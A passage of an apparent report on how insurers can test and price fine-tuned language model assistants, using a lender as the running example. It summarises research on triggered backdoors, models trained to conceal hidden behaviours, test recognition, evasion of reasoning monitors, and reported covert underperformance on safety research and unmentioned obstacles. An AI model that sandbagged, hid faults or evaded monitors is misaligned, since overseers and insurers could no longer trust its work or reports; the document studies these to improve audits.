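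AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board shows what a fuller process might look like. The team that owns the system first sets out its purpose, controls and tests. A separate team then challenges the test plan and pass marks, and internal audit checks whether the controls work. The result is a written conclusion that names the system, its operating limits, the remaining risks, the person accountable, and the changes that would prompt another review. A small lender won't have three teams, but it can ask somebody outside the project to challenge the tests.

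### What a fine-tuned model's file should add

Neither the general question list nor AIUC-1 calls for a full training record. The experiments on fine-tuning suggest that underwriters should ask for five more items.

| Record | What it should contain | How the underwriter can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Exact name, version and source; for open weights, a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) | Repeat tests on the original and find other policyholders with the same base |
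| Dataset history | Each batch's source and date; every model that wrote, edited or selected examples, with its base model and instructions; what filters removed | See whether a teacher and student share a base, and which batches to withdraw after a fault |
| Training settings | Method, adapter size, learning rate, batch size, number of steps, random seed, and any grader and its rules | Spot aggressive settings and repeat the run |
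| Saved checkpoints | Copies of the model or adapter from several points in training | Find when a fault appeared and return to an earlier copy |
| Before-and-after results | The same tests on the base and fine-tuned models, with the same judge, cut-offs and live templates | Separate what training changed from what was already there |

The fourth item takes little storage. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of a 27-billion-parameter model is about 54 gigabytes, and an adapter is far smaller. Early stopping depends on such copies, and a company that keeps only the final version cannot go back to a better-behaved one. Customers of a closed model usually cannot keep copies of the weights, so they must rely on whatever the provider stores.

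The before-and-after comparison can reveal a change that a single score hides. Suppose the lender asks both models the same 2,000 questions. The base model gives 6 harmful answers (0.3%) and the fine-tuned model gives 20 (1%). The rate has more than tripled, although the fine-tuned model's score of 99% might look reassuring on its own. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 such comparisons. If customers' questions resembled the test, the assistant would give about 2,000 harmful answers in 200,000 conversations, 1,400 of them due to the training.

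The comparison also helps in a dispute over what caused a loss, because it preserves evidence of how the base model answered beforehand. Without it, the lender has to reconstruct that evidence after a claim, when the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model.

Such a file could also hurt the lender. If the lender recorded the jump from 6 harmful answers to 20 and launched anyway, a claimant's lawyers could use that record to show carelessness. Some companies might therefore prefer not to run the comparison. An underwriter can discourage this by treating missing results as a bad sign and giving credit for a fault the applicant found and repaired.

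### Wrong answers and what an outside scan can see

Underwriters still take much of the file on the applicant's word. Trout and colleagues warn that policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, whether through misunderstanding or on purpose, and that a yearly form captures only one moment. They also cite two surveys that suggest underwriters are too trusting. In one, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

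Yes-or-no questions are particularly weak for fine-tuned models. The lender that used a model to select old staff letters for training could honestly answer no to "Do you train on synthetic data?" It would have to disclose that model if asked to list every model that wrote, edited or selected a training example. Similarly, "Which version is live, and when did you last train it?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Do you control changes to your models?"

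An applicant that gives a wrong answer can lose its cover. The rules vary between countries. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, if a business misrepresents its risk deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can treat the policy as void, refuse every claim and keep the premium. If the mistake was careless or innocent, the outcome depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. If it would have refused the risk, it can refuse all claims but must return the premium. If it would only have charged more, it can reduce each claim in proportion. Suppose the lender paid £30,000 when the true premium was £60,000. The insurer would owe half of each claim, so the lender would bear £1 million of a £2 million loss.

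Cyber insurers may also contest a claim if the company misstated its certification or let it lapse, according to Trout and colleagues. A deployer that cites AIUC-1 certification on its application should therefore tell its broker if it changes the model or misses a quarterly test.

Insurers can check some of an applicant's answers from outside the company. In September 2026, KYND, which supplies cyber risk data to insurers, launched a tool that needs only a company's web domain. Beinsure's *KYND launches AI detection tool for cyber insurance underwriting* (2026) reports that the tool can find chatbots, assistants, generative AI tools, and AI built into marketing or online-shopping systems, and can identify which AI crawlers a site allows. KYND's co-founder Melanie Hayes told Beinsure that underwriters had been "pricing AI exposure on trust". KYND has a commercial interest in saying so, but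 a scan like this could expose an applicant that denied using AI while running a chatbot on its home page.

A scan of public websites will not find an internal assistant that drafts letters for staff to send. If it finds a chatbot, it cannot show whether the lender fine-tuned the model or only gave it instructions. It also cannot show what data the lender used for fine-tuning, how the lender set the learning rate, or whether the lender kept earlier copies of the model.

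Trout and colleagues suggest getting more reliable information from cloud companies and model providers, as cyber insurers already do for security settings. With the lender's permission, the cloud company that ran the training could confirm the base model, the date and the settings. It could not vouch for the 5,000 practice conversations that the lender uploaded. The insurer needs access to the data and the model to assess those. Trout and colleagues recommend meaningfully lower premiums for applicants that grant this access.

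## Testing a fine-tuned model before cover is agreed

An insurer with access to the lender's data and model can test both before agreeing cover. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers run or require performance evaluations and red teaming. A performance evaluation measures how often a system fails under the conditions expected in use. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail to find out how badly it can do so. For some systems, they also recommend chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of the system to see how the rest performs. Performance evaluations and red teaming can both miss latent behaviour, and researchers have recently built tests aimed at it. The earliest of these is run before the lender has trained anything.

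### Forecasting from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict from a dataset how fine-tuning on it will change a model. Each forecast is about whether fine-tuning a particular base model on a particular dataset will make one named fault, such as deception or sycophancy, clearly more common.

A language model acting as auditor (GPT-5 in the experiments) first searches the dataset. It reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any patterns that might teach bad behaviour, and how common they are. A model then reads the report and scores how consistently the data push towards the fault in question, and the software averages five such readings. The forecast combines four numbers:

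- α, how often this fault appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs with other models and datasets
- γ, the score for how consistently the data push towards this fault
- B, the highest such score for any fault, which indicates how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour in general
- b, how often the base model already picks the bad answer in a multiple-choice test of this fault

A logistic regression turns them into a probability:

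p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b))

The researchers fitted the weights w to fine-tuning runs with known outcomes. The fitted formula depends almost entirely on B, which is consistent with the view that emergent misalignment spreads from the general character of the training examples. If the lender's old letters consistently mislead people in arrears, the forecast should rise for other faults too.

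To test the method, the team fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and checked for 16 faults, which gave more than 5,000 forecasting questions. They counted a fault as having appeared only if its rate rose significantly, and by more than the same model's rates drifted after harmless fine-tuning. They trained the forecaster on results from the 12 weaker models, then tested it on the five strongest, using datasets it had not seen.

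The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80, which means that it had an 80% chance of giving a higher probability to a random case in which the fault appeared than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so an underwriter who pastes a dataset into a chatbot and asks whether it is safe will learn very little. Once GPT-5.6 Sol had the four numbers, it ranked cases nearly as well as the forecaster (0.785), but its probabilities were much less accurate.

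An AUROC of 0.80 still leaves many false alarms. The forecaster was right about 70% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes. If it is equally accurate for both, roughly 40% of its warnings would be correct in the benchmark, where the fault appeared in about 22% of cases. With the same accuracy, fewer than 5% of its warnings would be correct on ordinary business datasets if only 2% of them cause the fault. A warning therefore justifies reading the data closely, but it is weak grounds for refusing cover.

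The method also has limits. It can forecast only faults that somebody has named, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on supervised fine-tuning with 1,000 examples. Because the auditor reads for content, it would presumably miss a trait passed on through lists of numbers. The results also come from multiple-choice questions. When the team used the forecaster to remove suspicious examples from a public chat dataset, models trained on the rest usually chose fewer bad answers. In open-ended conversations with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, however, the improvement over training on the unfiltered data was within the margin of error. This is a serious gap because borrowers would be having conversations with the model, not giving it multiple-choice questions.

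The forecaster needs only the dataset and the ability to query the base model, so it works with closed models. A dataset might fail because the forecaster predicts a 60% chance that training on it will make the model more deceptive, with a report that traces the problem to the arrears letters. The lender can rewrite those letters and run the forecast again before it pays for any training.

### Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base

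The obvious test is to ask the fine-tuned model and its base model the same questions. EMERGE, the benchmark from Domingues and colleagues, does this for eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour, with separate scoring rules for each. Two judging models from different companies score the answers.

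If the base model shows a behaviour at rate r and the fine-tuned model at rate r′, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Δ measures how much worse the model became after fine-tuning, as a fraction of how much worse it could have become. A model that gave deceptive answers on 50% of items before fine-tuning and 65% after has a Δ of 0.3. Because the items are chosen to provoke deception, the starting rate can be this high and does not indicate how often the model would deceive customers.

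For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, the researchers also trained a control, a second copy of the base model, on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, which indicates that the bad answers caused the shift, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself. A lender could do the same on a smaller scale by having trusted staff rewrite the answers in a sample of its data. If both copies get worse, the training settings may be at fault. If only the copy trained on the original answers gets worse, the fault is probably in the lender's archive.

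A single overall rate of misaligned answers can hide most of the changes in individual behaviours. Domingues and colleagues also put the eight open questions from the insecure-code experiment to all 104 of their fine-tuned models. The rate of misaligned answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the average size of the shift, but it was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on bad maths answers gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight questions, yet their average shift in deception was 0.31.

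The difference matters to an insurer because each behaviour leads to a different kind of claim. Deception might lead borrowers to sue over mis-sold loans, discrimination might prompt a regulator to investigate, and abusive content is more likely to cause embarrassment than a large loss. Two applicants whose models misbehave at the same overall rate could therefore need different exclusions.

EMERGE also weakens the earlier evidence that smaller models are safer. Susceptibility had no clear relationship with size across its eight models. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 had the largest average shift, 0.565, compared with 0.306 for a Llama model five times its size. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since its scores on three ordinary tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions fell by nearly seven points. Qwen3.8-27B shifted by only 0.001, possibly because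 the adapters changed only part of most of its layers. A company that trained all of that model's weights could not count on the same result.

EMERGE's main weakness for underwriting is that it leaves out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. This is good science, because a model that gives bad loan advice after training on bad loan advice has only learned what it was taught. But the insurer still pays for losses from that advice. The lender must therefore add its own questions about loans and ask them in the live system's format, since a model can behave well in plain conversation and badly in the template it was trained on.

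Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once. Schreiber and Goldstein found that repeating a run can change the result. With Llama 3.1 70B, the gap between the insecure-code model and its secure-code counterpart was twice as large with one random seed as with another, and was significant only in the larger case. A second run doesn't test the particular set of weights an insurer covers, but it does show whether the same data could produce a worse model when the lender retrains in June.

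The comparison requires only the ability to question the fine-tuned model and its base model, which must still be available. When a model fails, the result shows how much it shifted in each category, for example by 0.3 in deception and almost nothing elsewhere, and includes the answers behind those scores.

### Red teaming with the training data in hand

Red teamers look for a model's worst answers, and their success depends heavily on whether they know where to look. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) shows this. It studied models that attackers could have fine-tuned to give harmful help only in special circumstances, such as when a request was in code or followed a trigger. Many of these models looked fairly safe when tested with standard harmful requests. One model gave harmful answers to 4% of such requests, but to 57% when the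 tester put the trigger in front of each.

The lender's red team should therefore read the training data first and note the features that distinguish parts of it, such as a document template, a product, a branch or a type of customer. Each of these is a possible trigger, so the team can then ask the model difficult questions with that feature present. If only letters to people in arrears contain bad advice, testers who just ask for bomb-making instructions will not find it.

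Some techniques can draw out behaviour that a model doesn't show in its usual replies. A tester can supply the first words of the answer and let the model continue, or have the model write the customer's next message instead of its own. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried the second technique on a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When asked to write the user's side, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed who received the special treatment.

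Ready-made scenarios are less useful. Sheshadri and colleagues also used Petri, an automated red-teaming tool, with its 106 standard scenarios. An investigating model that could read the results identified hidden behaviours in 30.9% of attempts, compared with 35.5% when it only chatted with the models. Many of the scenarios concerned dramatic sabotage, and the investigating model wasted effort following them up. A lender needs scenarios about missed payments, complaints and confused or vulnerable borrowers.

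Red teaming requires little more than access to the finished system, although a provider may not let testers supply the start of an answer. If the model fails, the testers have a transcript that somebody else can reproduce. The transcript shows that a harmful answer is possible but not how often customers would receive one, so it helps an insurer estimate severity far more than frequency. A red team that finds nothing may have missed a setting in which the model misbehaves.

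### Audits that look for hidden behaviour

In an audit for hidden behaviour, the auditor tries to find out what training has put into a model without being told what to look for. Egler and colleagues gave this job to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. It could inspect the training data, question the models before and after fine-tuning, and run harmful requests in any format it chose. It then gave each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight harmful models, built to get past filters on training data, and five harmless ones. The table shows how much each kind of access helped.

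| What the auditor could use | Harmful models detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset | 56.2% | 60.1% |

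An insurer that can only chat with the model is close to guessing, so it has a strong reason to ask to see the data. The 56.2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because its 1% false-alarm rate represents a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, 20 for each of the five. When the researchers raised the threshold enough to remove that false alarm, detection with all tools fell to 6.2%. With only the data and questions, a lead auditor that reviewed ten separate audits detected 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. Models that had learned a bad trait from number lists were the hardest to detect.

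Some of the false alarms were also partly right. One benign fine-tune, on a language with little training data, had made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the auditor noticed. Egler and colleagues had to count this as a mistake because nobody had attacked the model, but an insurer would want to know about the drop in refusals.

AuditBench is a harder test because the auditor cannot see the training data and the models were also trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 such behaviours. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had the tested model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format.

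Hidden behaviours were easier to find in models trained on documents describing the behaviour than in models trained on example conversations, which are what most companies use. For the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and investigators with tools that examined the models' internals did worse than those with chat alone, by 3.8 percentage points on average. However, a lender is unlikely to have trained its assistant to conceal anything. AuditBench also gives no false-alarm rate, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and an investigator that must make ten guesses will report ten behaviours even for a model that has none.

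Another approach is to make the model describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a base model, each with a known behaviour, and trained one small adapter that made every copy describe its behaviour. They then attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on. It raised the success rate on AuditBench to 59%. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the lead may be negligible.

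The adapter tends to report behaviours that are not there. On two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of its answers mentioned something like this, but so did 15.8% of its answers on similar models that did not underperform. An underwriter who had put the chance of this fault at 2% should raise it only to about 4% after one such answer. The method also needs the model's weights and an expensive set of training models for each base model. After that it is cheap to use, so it might suit an insurer with fifty policyholders on the same open model better than it would suit a single policyholder.

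### Comparing the models' internals

When the lender holds the weights, a tester can compare the fine-tuned model directly with the original. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed both models 10,000 pieces of random web text and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the difference between the models' activations at each of the first five positions in the text and translated each average into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web text had nothing to do with finance.

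Across 33 fine-tuned models, an investigating model given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. But mixing unrelated data into the training removed most of the trace, and many companies do this. The method is also best at revealing the subject of the training, which the lender's insurer already knows, so a word like "loan" would be no surprise, but a word that doesn't belong in the lender's data would be worth following up.

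*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) requires less access. It compares the scores that the model gives to every possible next piece of text before and after fine-tuning, and lists the pieces whose scores rose most often. This works better than comparing activations when the training data are mixed. In tests on models with planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases. It needs the full list of scores, which providers of closed models do not usually supply.

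The best-looking figures come from comparing weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the weights, then watched for inputs that produced unusual activity along them. In the best case, this stopped 100% of triggered attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The method checks inputs as they arrive, so it can flag a trigger only when somebody uses it, which makes it more useful as a safeguard during the policy than as a test beforehand.

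None of these comparisons is enough alone. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran several of them on the same models and found that an attacker who knew which kind of comparison to expect could hide from it, and that no single method withstood every attempt. Some of the apparent warnings also appeared in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so ordinary fine-tuning had caused them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, advises treating an apparently new internal feature as a hypothesis, because fine-tuning may only have changed how the model represents an old one. If a model fails any of these tests, the tester therefore has a lead but still has to find a prompt that produces the behaviour.

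Human experts find this difficult too. Kocher and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which an auditing team had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities and on which tests. The team classified one of the five correctly.

### When a model recognises the test

All tests that involve questioning a model rely on it behaving the same way with customers. That is becoming less safe to assume for the strongest models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

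OpenAI reported a related problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

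The models that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune are much older, so the lender's assistant may be less prone to either problem. The same may not be true of the testers' tools, which use strong models to read the datasets, judge the answers and run the audits described above. Auditing a fine-tuned model is a kind of safety research, and if the auditor quietly does a poor job, the lender gets a clean report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) also reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. An auditor that did this might never report that it could not open half the training data.

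An insurer can check the auditor by adding two unlabelled models to the test, one with a fault that the tester planted and one that is clean. If the auditor misses the planted fault, the insurer has little reason to trust its report on the lender's model. If it reports a fault in the clean model, the insurer gets some idea of its false-alarm rate.

Testers can make the test harder for the assistant to recognise by replaying real conversations, with personal details removed, through the complete live system. They can also compare the test results with those from a short staff pilot. If the assistant gives harmful answers noticeably more often in the pilot than on similar questions in the test, the test score should not count.

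### A minimum test plan

No published standard sets out a testing plan for fine-tuned models in this detail, so the plan below is a judgement based on the evidence above. It suits a system like the lender's, but a system that can move money or give medical advice needs more testing.

1. **Fix the pass marks.** Before training, the lender and insurer agree in writing which faults matter, which judging model will score them and what result counts as a failure.
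2. **Read the data.** Somebody outside the project runs a forecast and reads the examples behind any warning, along with a sample from each distinct part of the archive. The lender corrects the data before training.
3. **Train twice and keep checkpoints.** The second run uses a different random seed. If the two models behave differently, the lender should expect the same when it retrains.
4. **Compare with the base model.** The tester puts the same questions to the base model and both fine-tuned versions: a set covering several separate behaviours, a set of harmful requests to check refusals, a short test of general ability, and at least 2,000 questions of the lender's own. The last set must include loans, arrears and complaints. The tester asks everything both in plain conversation and in the live template.
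5. **Red team the finished system.** Testers who have read the data spend several days on the formats, topics and customer groups that stand out in it.
6. **Audit for hidden behaviour.** An auditing model gets the data and both versions of the model, and works through at least ten separate audits. The tester adds one model with a planted fault and one clean model. If the lender holds the weights, the tester also compares the models' internals.
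7. **Record exactly what passed.** The report names the version, instructions, filters and template, and keeps every transcript. The results apply to that combination only.

A lender using a closed model may be unable to save checkpoints or compare the model's internals, but it can still do the rest of the testing. If it can't afford an outside audit, the fourth step is the one to keep, because it finds the most common faults and needs the least expertise.

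An application can continue after the model fails a test. The lender can remove the bad data and retrain, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or narrow what the assistant may discuss. The tester should then use new questions, because Chen and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of safety training can fit a model to the tests that exposed its misbehaviour. A lender that has seen the questions could do this unintentionally. The insurer can also offer cover that excludes the failed behaviour, although it may be hard to tell whether the exclusion applies to a borrower's claim.

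Passing every step still leaves room for a rare fault, since a run of clean answers only limits how common harmful ones can be.

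## From test results to a premium

The insurer has to set the price using the test results and a good deal of judgement, because it has no past claims to work from. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that no history of settled claims exists yet even for AI agents in general.

### The pricing formula

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula:

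premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Few records of *severity* exist, and public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever give exact costs, so Trout and colleagues suggest using data from similar incidents that did not involve AI. Lenders have long paid for wrong advice from their staff, and a borrower's loss doesn't depend much on whether a person or a model gave the advice. Red teaming helps estimate the largest losses. If determined testers cannot get the assistant to reveal another customer's account, the underwriter has some reason to expect fewer very large privacy claims.

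Until claims data build up, insurers can use performance evaluations to estimate the *probability* of a loss. Unlike an industry average, these evaluations measure the applicant's own system as it is now.

Insurers usually estimate *exposure* from revenue or company size. Trout and colleagues would rather count actual use, such as the number of requests. A model provider could report this automatically, just as some car insurers record how their customers drive.

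*System specification* raises or lowers the price for features, such as filters and human checks, that seem to affect risk even though nobody can measure by how much. Other kinds of insurance suggest how large this adjustment could be. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear insurers whose premiums differ by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers that give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. *Sector* matters because a mistake that can bring in a regulator in financial services may not do so in stock control. The *accumulation loading* is an extra charge for accumulation risk.

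Dividing by one minus the profit margin makes profit a share of the premium. With a 10% margin, the premium for a risk that costs $90,000 is $100,000. The formula omits expenses, which Werner and Modlin's actuarial textbook, *Basic Ratemaking*, includes in the same equation as premium, losses and profit. An underwriter can fix this by setting a premium that covers the cost of the risk after both expenses and profit are deducted.

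Multiplying so many factors makes it easy to count the same thing twice. If the tester left the filters on, the measured failure rate already includes their effect, so a further discount for them would be a mistake. Likewise, if the severity figure came from lenders' own complaints, it already reflects the sector. It seems safer to set these factors to 1 unless they capture something the tests left out, such as a team that can switch the assistant off within minutes.

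Ignoring differences between customers can be worse. Xu and colleagues simulated a portfolio in which everyone using the same product paid the same price for each task. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial companies received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Pricing by customer, task and the agent's recorded actions cut the average error from $17,700 to $569. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers' own rules defined the losses it had to predict, but it is believable that the method reduces error.

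### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a tester puts 3,000 questions to the assistant and finds no harmful answer. If the assistant fails at a true rate p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for series of more than 30 operations without a particular complication. For 3,000 clean answers, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000.

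The rule holds only if the tests resemble real use, so clean answers in plain chat don't bound the failure rate under the live template. The tests also have to be independent, so 300 questions asked ten times each give weaker evidence than 3,000 different ones. The judge has to detect failures too, and a judging model that misses half of them doubles the bound to one in 500.

Even when these conditions hold, the upper bound is a poor number to multiply by a cost. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain why in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, using the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder came out at 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound for the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the researchers' best estimate, so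 the supposedly cautious figure made the danger look smaller.

Caution can also hurt an insurer, because charging everyone for the worst plausible failure rate invites adverse selection. Combining several cautious figures makes the problem worse because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, the pessimism compounds. Multiplying a worst-case failure rate by a worst-case claim rate and a worst-case cost gives an annual loss that will almost never occur.

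An expected loss needs the average of the plausible rates. The Bayesian way to get it is to begin with a *prior*, a description of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and update it with the results. For a common family of priors with two settings, a and b, the average rate after n clean tests is

a / (a + b + n)

The settings a and b are equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b tests. The *Jeffreys prior*, a standard choice for someone with little information, sets both to 0.5 and gives about one failure in 6,000 here. A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, sets both to 1 and gives one in 3,000. Both priors are meant to represent near-ignorance, but the uniform prior's estimate is twice as high.

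Winkler and colleagues object that such priors also put half their weight on failure rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a product on sale. They would base the prior on real knowledge instead. If an insurer's experience with similar assistants amounted to one failure in 2,000 tests, its estimate of the failure rate after another 3,000 tests without a failure would be one in 5,000. Few insurers can have much experience of that kind yet, so the Jeffreys prior is a reasonable stopgap.

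### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single clean answer doesn't show how likely the question is to produce a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, estimated that chance for each test question. A question with a one-in-500 chance of producing a harmful output will usually look safe when asked once, but it is a sign that a much larger set of questions may contain riskier ones.

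The researchers converted each chance into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Statistical theory suggests that among the riskiest questions the scores should follow a straight line:

log(share of questions scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in a test set, then extended the line to estimate how dangerous the worst question would be in a far larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

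For an insurer, the more relevant forecast is whether a particular harmful output will appear at all during a long period of use. Forecasts of this based on 1,000 test questions were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20. They are far too imprecise for setting a premium, though they might help an insurer choose which applicants to examine more closely. The method also fits its line to only ten questions, so a different sample can give a different line. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when customers ask different kinds of questions from the testers.

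Measuring such small chances by asking the same question over and over is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper way in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, collected answers from this unsafe version, and then corrected for the alteration. If h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from k answers is

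estimated chance = (1/k) × Σ h × (original model's probability of the answer / unsafe version's probability of it)

If 100 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original model, the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 100/500 divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. Finding that rate by ordinary sampling would take tens of thousands of answers. Across five open-weight models, the method's estimates generally matched brute-force estimates while using a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

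The method requires access to the weights, so it suits a lender with an open-weight model. It also depends on an AI judge. The experiments covered only single questions to fairly small models, whereas a borrower may exchange a dozen messages with the assistant.

Testers can miss harmful behaviour if they ask each question only once or in only one wording. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but to 74.0% of them at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when given the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings. A lender's tester would therefore do better to ask about missed payments in many different ways than to repeat one well-chosen question.

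Angell and colleagues also used 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst result among the other 70%, with good accuracy. But both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, which made the task easier than predicting what strangers will ask. Neither team's method can reveal a trigger that is missing from the test questions.

### How insurers price a performance guarantee

One kind of AI cover already has a workable pricing method. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 under the name aiSure. A software company might promise that its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions, and Munich Re pays the customers' losses if the model falls short. A company can also insure a model it uses itself. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that this includes fine-tuned models and that a model's quality and the stability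 of its performance determine the premium.

Munich Re first looks at how the company trains, monitors and updates the model, including whether the training data were representative. It then uses past performance to estimate the chance of future underperformance. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by Munich Re's underwriting lead for AI risks in North America, describes the cover as insuring errors above the expected rate. The customer pays for errors up to that rate, and the insurer reviews how performance has varied over time, between subsets of the data and under stress tests.

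A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how much stability matters. A fraud detector catches 98.6% of fraud in an average year, and its maker guarantees 98%. It handles 100,000 fraudulent transactions a year, each costing $500 if missed. If its annual catch rate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, the expected payout is about $5,900 a year. If the standard deviation is 0.8 points, the expected payout is about $52,500. Doubling the variability makes the guarantee about nine times as expensive, even though the average catch rate is the same.

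Munich Re also uses research on *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that gives each prediction a range of possible answers and a confidence level for that range. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (2024) reverses the method by finding a range that matches the model's answer and using that range's confidence level to estimate the chance of a mistake. In Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, Michael von Gablenz, who heads the company's AI insurance team, says the findings inform its pricing. Conformal prediction's usual guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones, a weakness it shares with the rule of three.

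A chatbot is harder to guarantee than a fraud detector because its prompts have no single correct answer. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* therefore ties the cover to one specified task, with a clear limit on what users can ask, an agreed definition of a false or harmful answer, and tests that represent the full range of inputs. If the base model gets worse, the insurer can pause the guarantee, move the threshold or change the fee. On those terms a lender could probably insure the share of answers that misstate a repayment date, but it could not insure misbehaviour in general.

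Other insurers also offer such cover. Mosaic, based in Bermuda, has joined with Munich Re to offer up to €15 million of cover that pays out automatically when a defined failure occurs, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, told the newspaper that the insurer sets the threshold separately for each risk. One example was a property valuation model guaranteed to come within 10% of the sale price.

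Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to errors that are frequent and cheap, whereas a triggered behaviour is rare and expensive. If a hidden fault ruins 40 borrowers in a million conversations, it raises the error rate by only 0.004 percentage points, so the lender could lose millions while the error rate stays within the guaranteed limit.

### A worked premium for ordinary failures

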